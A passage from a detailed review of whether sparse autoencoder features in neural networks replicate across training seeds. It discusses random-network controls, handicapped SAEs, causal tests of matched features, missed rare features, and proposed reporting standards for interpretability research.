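- a control that kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random input vector

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described 100 latents from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. The control scored near chance. Descriptions of latents from the trained and randomized models had similar scores in many settings, especially at the larger sizes, and the SAEs had broadly similar reconstruction measures. SAEs trained on a billion tokens gave similar results.

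The random networks' latents mostly respond to single tokens. One was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the name of a company. The explainer described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something, which is a good example of explainer bias. If the same explainer described the matching latent from another run, it might well make the same mistake, and the two descriptions would agree even though both were wrong.

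Such latents would probably replicate across SAE seeds too. A random network with fixed weights still turns the same token into similar vectors, and any SAE can find a direction for a token that is common enough. This is still a prediction, because Heap and colleagues used five seeds on their smallest model to measure the uncertainty of the scores and did not match latents across seeds. Testing it would take little compute: train two SAEs with different seeds on one randomized network and count the matching latents.

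Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why random networks yield such features. One is that the input already has a sparse structure, which random weights preserve. If an input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of values and $D$ contains one direction for each, then multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse values are the same. Random networks may also create sparse structure themselves. When Heap and colleagues passed unstructured Gaussian noise through a small random network, an SAE could represent the output almost as sparsely as the output from structured data. If random networks do create this structure, the architecture alone could produce what look like features.

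The "Stark" latent's direction is in the activations, and the random network does pass on information about the token, so calling the latent simply false would be too strong. It becomes an artefact when somebody presents it as evidence of what the model learned during training.

The experiment also doesn't show that trained networks have nothing more to find, and Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim this. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens:

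$$H = -\sum_t q_t \ln q_t$$

where $q_t$ is token $t$'s share of the latent's total activity in its top examples. A latent that responds to one token scores 0, and one that responds equally to 20 tokens scores 3.0. In trained models this entropy rose from layer to layer, while in randomized ones it tended to stay lower. Only the trained models had latents with both high entropy and well-scoring descriptions. This measure isn't a direct test of abstraction, but it picks out features that need more explanation than a common token.

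Earlier comparisons were more favourable to SAEs. Heap and colleagues cite work on one-layer transformers in which description scores separated trained from random networks, and work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language differs from chess because the sparse structure of language already corresponds to meaning. Researchers therefore need to run the random-network control for each kind of data and model.

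### How much of an SAE has to be learned?

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomized the SAE. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and compared them with three handicapped versions:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions, so only the encoder and biases can learn.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so each latent responds to a random direction and only the threshold and decoder can learn.
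- A soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each vector must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents per token, averaged over three seeds. Probing measures how accurately the single best latent identifies a concept, where guessing gives 0.5. Editing measures whether swapping latent values can change one fact in the model's answers without changing others, for example moving Paris to Japan while people there still speak French.

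| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Soft-frozen SAEs also had description scores of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard metrics aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

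This conclusion seems right for description scores and probing. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will track almost any concept by chance. The editing result is weaker than it looks. The score averages how often the target attribute changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. The frozen decoder's gain over that baseline is only about a quarter of the trained SAE's.

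The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on editing, but it is much less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within the permitted range of any starting vector is below $10^{-315}$, but a decoder vector can be useful without reaching the feature. It can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting vector and have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting vector, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$.

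The paper's variations suggest that this small learned part matters a lot. With decoder vectors fixed at uniformly random directions, editing scored 0.56. Letting each vector turn by up to 18 degrees raised the score to 0.68, closing three quarters of the gap to the fully trained SAE's score. The trained SAEs were significantly better than the handicapped ones in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds each, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the two kinds perform equally well.

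Cross-seed matching should expose these baselines where the benchmarks don't. Suppose two soft-frozen SAEs with different seeds each turn a vector as far as they can towards the same feature. Each vector then has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, but the rest of it comes from an unrelated random start, so the cosine between the two vectors is only about 0.36. Even the starting vectors closest to the feature would give less than 0.5, so nearly all the latents would fail at the usual cut-off of 0.7. This is only a calculation, but it suggests that agreement across seeds can rule out artefacts of the random start, though not the single-token features of a random network, which have the same source in every run.

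### Do matched features do the same thing?

A stricter kind of replication compares what features do. Let $a$ and $b$ be the decoder vectors of two matched latents, with activations $z_a$ and $z_b$ on the same token. There are three basic tests:

- **Removal:** replace the activation $h$ with $h - z_a a$, then separately with $h - z_b b$, and compare how the model's predictions change.
- **Substitution:** replace $h$ with $h - z_a a + z_b b$, and check whether the second latent restores what removing the first one destroyed.
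- **Steering:** add a multiple of $a$ or of $b$ while the model writes, and compare the resulting text.

Substitution shows how loose the usual cut-off is. If both latents are equally active and their cosine is $c$, removing the first causes a squared error of $z^2$ in the activation, and substituting the second leaves an error of

$$\|za - zb\|^2 = z^2(2 - 2c)$$

Substitution repairs 80 per cent of the squared error at a cosine of 0.9, 40 per cent at 0.7, and none at 0.5. The effect on the model's predictions matters most, and it may be smaller or larger because later layers respond more strongly to some directions than to others. For the same reason, two latents with a low cosine can have the same effect on predictions.

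In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) claim to have found something like this. They studied physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy an equation such as the one for heat flow. For each of six equations they trained three networks, and on each network's 128-dimensional activations they trained three SAEs with 512 latents. Matched latents from different SAE seeds had an average cosine of only 0.35, and 1 to 2 per cent exceeded 0.7. Random directions would score just under 0.3, so the individual features hardly replicated. This is unsurprising, since the uniqueness theorem described earlier can't apply to 128-dimensional activations when more than 64 latents are active at once, and these SAEs averaged 77 to 141.

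Patil and colleagues nevertheless report stable causal effects. They removed latents that tracked physical quantities and measured how much of the space-time domain contained 80 per cent of the resulting change. The average was 32 per cent for SAE latents and 59 per cent for principal components, a standard set of perpendicular directions. They conclude that this localization belongs to the network's representation rather than to any particular SAE.

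The evidence doesn't establish that. The stability they cite is across networks, and their procedure intervenes with only the first of the three SAEs for each network. They report a spread across network seeds below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the table they cite gives spreads of 0.11 to 0.33. Those figures may also include differences between concepts, in which case the table doesn't show the stability across seeds.

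There is also a problem with the measure. Because the activations feed directly into a linear output, removing latent $k$ with strength $\alpha$ changes the output by

$$\Delta u = \alpha\, z_k\, (W_{out} d_k)$$

where $d_k$ is the decoder vector and $W_{out}$ the output weights. The factor in brackets is the same everywhere in the domain, so the map of the effect has exactly the shape of the latent's activity. The intervention shows how strongly the latent affects the output, but where it does so was already known from the activations. An SAE trained to be sparse will tend to have more concentrated activity than principal components, with or without a special causal role.

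The comparison with control latents should show whether the localization is specific to the chosen features, but it is unclear which sign would support that. By the paper's formula, a negative value means that the chosen latent has the more concentrated effect, and four of the six averages are positive. The discussion, however, treats positive values as favourable. The study does establish low agreement between directions. Testing functional replication would require making the same intervention in all three SAEs for each network, then comparing the effect maps for the same physical quantity.

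The weight-regularization study links consistency to steering in a language model. It adds a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights:

$$\lambda_w\left(\|W_{enc}\|^2 + \|W_{dec}\|^2\right)$$

In TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of live latents with a counterpart in another run from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. To test steering, the study sampled 300 live latents each from SAEs trained with and without the penalty. It added the decoder vectors of those with valid descriptions to the model's activations on three prompts, and GPT-5.1 judged whether the text had changed in relation to the described concept. Steering succeeded in 6.3 per cent of trials without the penalty and 13.0 per cent with it.

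Both gains are smaller than they first appear. The penalty eliminated about 90 per cent of the latents, leaving 1,699 out of 16,384, so the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600. That is a real improvement, but much smaller than the rise in percentage terms. Of the 300 regularized latents, 115 had no valid description and were left out of the steering test. Counting them all as failures would lower the success rate to 8.0 per cent, and the difference between that and 6.3 per cent could easily be chance.

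*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* suggests that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, but leaves the comparison with a smaller unregularized SAE to future work. It also doesn't test whether matched latents from two seeds steer the model in the same way. The result therefore shows that consistency and steering can improve together, perhaps because both benefit from a smaller dictionary, but not that features which replicate are better for steering.

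### Real features that don't come back

The opposite error is to dismiss a real feature because another run missed it. Suppose a second SAE run would miss a real but rare feature 90 per cent of the time and an artefact 98 per cent of the time. A failed match then lowers the odds that the feature is real by only 8 per cent. If the feature is real, we would need 29 further runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it again.

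Synthetic data shows that SAEs do miss real features for this reason. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs of the matching size. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. When some features were much more common than others, it recovered 43 per cent, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. If recovery strictly followed frequency, an SAE that recovered 43 per cent of the features would miss those active on fewer than about one input in 1,100, and an SAE that recovered 8 per cent would miss those active on fewer than about one in 35.

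Every feature in this test was real by construction, including the thousands that the SAEs missed. The SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, so the reconstruction gave little sign of what was missing. The three weaker variants also did badly when all features were equally common, so rarity wasn't their only problem. BatchTopK, for example, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features while explaining about 67 per cent of the variance.

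Korznikov and colleagues dismiss TopK's success as an artefact of the simplified data, because on Gemma the handicapped TopK SAEs scored nearly as well as the trained one. But if, as they argue, the benchmarks can't show whether an SAE has learned true features, similar scores can't show that the trained SAE failed to learn them. The synthetic result may still not carry over to real models, since real features are correlated and the synthetic ones were independent.

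Song and colleagues' warning about favouring common patterns therefore deserves to be taken seriously, and the weight-regularization study shows how the problem could arise. A developer who looked only at the share of matching latents would prefer the regularized SAE, even though it had lost nine tenths of its dictionary. Some of the lost latents were probably redundant, but others may have represented something rare, and the matching score doesn't distinguish between them. Reporting the number of matched features in each frequency band would at least show such a loss.

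Rarity doesn't explain every failed match, since Paulo and Belrose found many unmatched latents that were active more often than shared ones. When a latent is rare, researchers can test whether rarity explains the failed match. For example, a second run lacked the latent for country names in Supreme Court citations. A researcher could retrain with several new seeds on text that contains many more such citations, then run the same SAEs on a randomized copy of the model. If the latent returns only in the trained model, its earlier absence was probably due to rarity. If it returns in both, the citations alone may be enough to produce it.

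## How are results usually reported, and what reporting standards have been proposed?

SAE papers usually report how well a dictionary reconstructs activations and how sparse it is, both of which can be measured from a single training run. Song and colleagues list reconstruction error, explained variance and sparsity as the metrics that researchers usually prioritize. They also point out that reconstruction error can't determine how sparse a dictionary should be, because it keeps falling as more latents are allowed to be active. Papers about interpretability often add an average description score and a few selected examples. Two runs can have similar results on all of these and still share few features.

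### How good is the evidence about usual practice?

Van der Ben and colleagues include a narrative review of SAE evaluation practices, which they call a survey. They don't explain how they chose the papers or count how many use each metric, so the review shows what researchers measure but not how often. They class reconstruction error, sparsity and loss recovery (how much of the model's predictive performance remains when the reconstruction replaces the activations) as proxies, because these metrics measure how well the optimization went, not what the features mean.

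Their review also explains why an average description score is hard to interpret without details. Larger explainers write better descriptions, and showing them more examples raises scores slightly. Features from later layers and larger dictionaries tend to score lower. If one paper reports an average of 0.80 and another reports 0.75, any of these differences could explain the gap.

The review gives no count of papers that train more than one SAE, so the evidence that single runs are common comes from individual cases. Van der Ben and colleagues themselves varied the text, examples, explainer and wording, but not the SAE's seed. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues tested their feature groups on one published SAE. Venhoff and colleagues are an exception. They retrained their 15-latent SAE with five seeds, though retraining such a small dictionary takes little compute.

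Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined the related question of whether interpretability papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. They chose ten papers to cover several methods, including circuit discovery, SAEs and probing, and a single coder classified them.

| What the coder looked for | Yes | Partly | No |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A section listing the assumptions behind causal claims | 0 | 6 | 4 |
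| A test that could have falsified an assumption | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| A validation score used in place of stated assumptions | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The last row records whether a paper treats a good score as causal evidence without stating the assumptions this requires. For example, if steering with a latent changes a model's behaviour, this is evidence that the direction has an effect, but it doesn't show that the model itself uses that direction as a basic unit. Showing that requires what Lin and Liu call dictionary basis recoverability, the assumption that the SAE finds the model's true feature directions and not an arbitrary rotation of them. All three SAE papers in the sample were marked "yes" in this row.

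Lin and Liu acknowledge that ten hand-picked papers can't show how common the problem is, so they had two people code 30 papers using only the titles, abstracts and basic publication details. Neither coder found a dedicated section on assumptions in any paper, but this is weak evidence because an abstract would rarely reveal whether the paper has such a section. Either 19 or 26 of the papers substituted a validation score for assumptions, depending on how one resolves disagreements between the coders.

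Lin and Liu also read too much into one result. Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one, and Lin and Liu conclude that basis recoverability fails. But a smaller dictionary could recover some true features correctly and have no room for the rest. It seems best to treat the audit as documentation of ten papers. Others can check it because Lin and Liu released their evidence for each classification. They did not ask whether each paper's authors had trained a second SAE, although doing so is one of the most direct ways to test basis recoverability.

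### What have replications counted as success?

Anthropic's 2023 dictionary-learning paper trained SAEs on a small one-layer transformer. Later that year, Neel Nanda published *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, an early replication that used a different one-layer model. He therefore tested whether the method worked again, not whether Anthropic's individual features recurred. In his replication, the uninterpretable encoder direction described earlier recurred with other seeds, so recurrence should not be treated as success.

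Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested a newer method that uses cross-layer transcoders in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. Researchers had already partly worked out the mechanism it was tested on. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding the same activations. A cross-layer transcoder also predicts the outputs of later MLPs. Goodfire trained one on GPT-2 with 49,152 features in each of the 12 layers.

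The task was to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a plausible two-digit year. Hanna and colleagues showed in 2023 that certain MLP neurons work together to suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire built an attribution graph for the 1711 sentence and took the 16 most influential features for each of the ten most likely answers, up to 160 in total. It then measured how those features affected every possible answer for about 100 starting years, and selected by hand some that had particularly clear or interesting interpretations.

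They counted the replication as a success because the transcoder had found relevant, interpretable features, including unexpected ones for whether a number is odd or even. But they also found differences from the original neurons. One influential feature promoted late years, especially those above 60, whatever the starting year was, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another affected the answer only for starting years between 6 and 14, and promoted answers from about 10 to 30.

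Goodfire describes the lack of dependence on the starting year as puzzling, but it follows largely from the measure. Let $a_f(Y)$ be the activation of feature $f$ for starting year $Y$, $d_f^{(i)}$ the vector it contributes at layer $i$, and $u_Z$ the output direction for answer $Z$. The effect on that answer is

$$\text{attr}(f,Y,Z) = a_f(Y)\Big(\sum_{i \ge \ell} d_f^{(i)}\Big)\cdot u_Z$$

where $\ell$ is the feature's own layer. Only $a_f(Y)$ depends on the starting year. A different starting year can make the feature's whole effect stronger or weaker, but it can't move the point at which the feature switches from suppressing answers to promoting them. So no single feature could perform the comparison for every starting year.

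A fairer test would add up the effects of many features and compare the total with the neurons' total effect. It would also need to draw the features from sentences with a wide range of starting years, since a search based on 1711 will miss features that matter only for 1780. Hanna and colleagues did combine statistics from many prompts when they selected components.

Goodfire had a reference mechanism to compare against, which most replications of SAE features lack. The agreement supports the claim that the method can find relevant structure. But the team used its best transcoder for the whole analysis, so it didn't test whether a second transcoder would contain the same features. The features were selected by hand, so they show that some of the 160 are interpretable, but not what share.

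### What would the proposals require?

Song and colleagues recommend that anyone who develops SAE architectures, runs benchmarks or trains dictionaries for others to use routinely report PW-MCC. In their experience, two or three runs are enough for a stable estimate. They make an exception for one-off applied work with a fixed architecture, where longer training or a wider search over settings may be a better use of compute. They add that researchers who skip the measure should treat its absence as a limitation.

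This exception is reasonable given the training required, but applied papers are often the ones that make claims about particular features, and an average for the whole dictionary wouldn't help them much. Developers of shared dictionaries could publish the best match for every latent along with the average, so that applied researchers could look up the features they rely on. This would take no extra training because the matching procedure already computes these values.

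*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* adds a random baseline for each measure, the agreement between activations, and error bars that account for runs appearing in several pairs. The baselines take little compute because random dictionaries need no training. The error bars can take more because they are computed by leaving out one run at a time, which requires at least three runs so that a pair remains to compare. With only three runs, each of these estimates depends on a single pair.

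The Minimum Reporting Checklist from van der Ben and colleagues concerns descriptions and their scores. It has five fields:

- the name, size and domain of the evaluation corpus
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability, either the ICC or the overlap between top-ranked features

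The checklist omits the scorer, even though van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that it can affect scores and cite evidence that smaller scorers give lower ones. It also has no field for how researchers chose the non-activating texts, which can make the test much easier or harder. Nor does it ask for the number of SAEs trained, so researchers could complete it without revealing that every result came from one seed.

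Lin and Liu propose a disclosure standard under which a paper's abstract states whether the paper makes a causal claim and, if so, names the strategy that supports it. The main text should list the assumptions by number, with the evidence for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Each core assumption also needs a test, a sensitivity analysis, or a statement of what finding would count against it.

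Researchers could write in an SAE paper that their claim about a latent assumes basis recoverability, and that failing to find the latent with new seeds would count against it. This statement would help readers, but it would satisfy the requirement without anyone training a second SAE. Papers that describe features without making causal claims would be exempt.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, propose changing the review process instead. Researchers could post replications, negative results and criticisms of specific experiments on an online platform at any time, including after publication. Users would turn recurring lessons into guidelines and keep revising them. Other tools would trace the assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, and warn people following the claim if one of them failed.

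Their motivating case concerns small neural networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) published contradictory accounts of how such networks do this, and both papers passed peer review. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that both accounts were partly right but could not be compared directly because their methods differed. This case supports continued review after publication. It is less clear that replication in the sense used here would have helped, because two teams can find the same structure in every run and still disagree about the algorithm it implements.

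Lan and colleagues make a similar point with an invented example, in which a study claims to have found the components that help a model flag possible heart attacks. Auditors repeat the experiment with new seeds and get effects of similar size, but then notice that the study measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". When they compare "urgent" directly with "non-urgent", several of the supposedly important components have little effect or even a negative one. This can happen if a component raises the probability of both answers and lowers that of unrelated ones. The original result would still replicate every time, because each run measures only the probability of "urgent".

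One example guideline is to check whether features reappear across several SAE training runs, but it doesn't specify how many runs or how close a match has to be. The same proposal uses "replication" for repeating exactly the same study and "reproduction" for repeating it under varied conditions, which differs from the National Academies' terminology. A shared platform would have to settle on definitions early, or users would file the same kind of result under opposite labels.

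*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) proposes evaluating research by running its code. Lan and colleagues also suggest that AI agents could do this for papers on their platform. Running the original code with the original seed would reveal missing files, undocumented settings and numbers that don't follow from the procedure. But if everything worked, it would produce the same dictionary, so evaluators would have to change the seed to learn whether the features replicate.

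The table compares the proposals on the four criteria and on the cost in SAE training.

| Proposal | Criteria covered | Extra SAE training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine PW-MCC (Song and colleagues) | Overlap and the geometry of single directions, combined in one average | One or two runs |
| Null-calibrated measures | The same, relative to chance, plus agreement in activity | At least one run, or two for error bars |
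| Minimum Reporting Checklist (van der Ben and colleagues) | Explanation | None, but repeated scoring |
| Disclosure of assumptions (Lin and Liu) | None directly | None required |
| Continuous reviewing (Lan and colleagues) | Potentially all; one example guideline covers overlap | Depends on what reviewers repeat |
| Running the code | Whatever the original paper measured | None if the weights are public, otherwise one run |

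None of these proposals specifically requires a count of live or distinct features, or a comparison of subspaces. Song and colleagues list subspace alignment among the broader notions of equivalence that future work should define. For now, researchers could follow every proposal in the table and still miss that their unmatched latents span the same plane in every run.

Evidence of adoption is mostly indirect. Lan and colleagues cite the 2025 preprint by Song and colleagues as the basis for their guideline on repeated SAE runs, so at least one proposal has influenced another. Venhoff and colleagues and A S and colleagues both measured agreement across seeds in applied studies, but they reported measures other than PW-MCC. Lan and colleagues and Song and colleagues published their proposals at ACL 2026, a major conference on language processing, which suggests that reviewers found them worth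 discussing but doesn't show that researchers follow them. Lan and colleagues' platform depends on active users, whom they say they haven't yet gathered. Lin and Liu have written templates for different methods and want conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR to add their protocol to submission checklists.

### Are the standards too expensive?

Training a single SAE two or three times doubles or triples the compute required. The total grows quickly when researchers compare architectures. Song and colleagues tested seven SAE variants on Pythia at six sparsity settings each. Three seeds per setting would require 126 SAEs instead of 42.

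Training the second SAE on less data to save money would make the dictionary look less stable than it is, because agreement keeps rising long after reconstruction has levelled off. It would be better to train two complete SAEs for the final configuration and skip the repeats for configurations already rejected on other grounds.

One-to-one matching can also become slow for very wide dictionaries. Matching a million latents would take about 3,500 times as long as matching 65,536, which is more than a year if the smaller comparison took three hours. Nearest-neighbour matching avoids this problem, so the long running time is a reason to switch methods rather than skip the comparison.

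The checklist costs much less. At the price Paulo and colleagues estimated, describing 250 latents five times would cost about 25 cents. Scoring would add to this, but cost does not seem like a serious objection to repeating the evaluation on a sample of that size.

### Is it too early for standards?

Interpretability methods change quickly, and a fixed standard could outlast the method it was written for or discourage researchers from trying new ones. Lan and colleagues reply that general techniques such as steering and activation patching (swapping activations between prompts to see what changes) have lasted, and that their guidelines would be minimal and open to revision. They also argue against waiting, because a large and inconsistent literature would be harder to organize later.

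Others expect researchers to adopt more consistent methods on their own. Song and colleagues respond that instability remains under-reported even for widely used methods, and that shared benchmarks would speed up progress. They accept that exploring features from a single run is useful, but argue that claims about causes or safety need a quantified level of stability.

Both sides have a point, because researchers can report a stability score without the field requiring a minimum one. It seems too early to set a minimum score, since how stable an SAE looks depends on the measure, as the conflicting TopK results illustrate, and nobody has shown what score is enough for a given use. But that is a reason to report more information. If researchers published the weights from every run, others could later apply whatever measure the field settles on.

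Standards can also be too flexible to have much effect. Researchers might fill a section on assumptions with boilerplate, so Lin and Liu say that guidance for reviewers should distinguish substantive statements from perfunctory ones. Their own audit suggests that this will be difficult. Their two coders agreed on whether an abstract disclosed assumptions in only 57 per cent of cases, often because they differed over whether informal remarks on limitations counted. Lin and Liu take this as evidence that papers need clearer statements. A numbered section would make it easy to see whether a statement exists, but reviewers would still have to judge its quality.

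### What happens when the scores become targets?

Once reviewers expect a stability score, researchers have a reason to raise it in ways that don't improve the features. Song and colleagues, who introduced PW-MCC, already chose the sparsity setting with the highest score for each variant, and they recommend the measure for choosing settings. A developer could also raise the score by using a narrower dictionary or dropping rare features. Song and colleagues' safeguard is to report it alongside reconstruction and sparsity, and to break it down by how often features are active. It would still be better to choose settings with one group of seeds and report agreement among new ones, so that a lucky choice doesn't inflate the published score.

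The stability field in the Minimum Reporting Checklist is easier to exploit because it doesn't specify which part of the pipeline to vary. Researchers could vary only the wording of the descriptions, which hardly affects most scores, then describe their scores as highly reliable and still satisfy the checklist. Requiring them to vary the draw of examples, as the Stability Check does by default, would prevent this.
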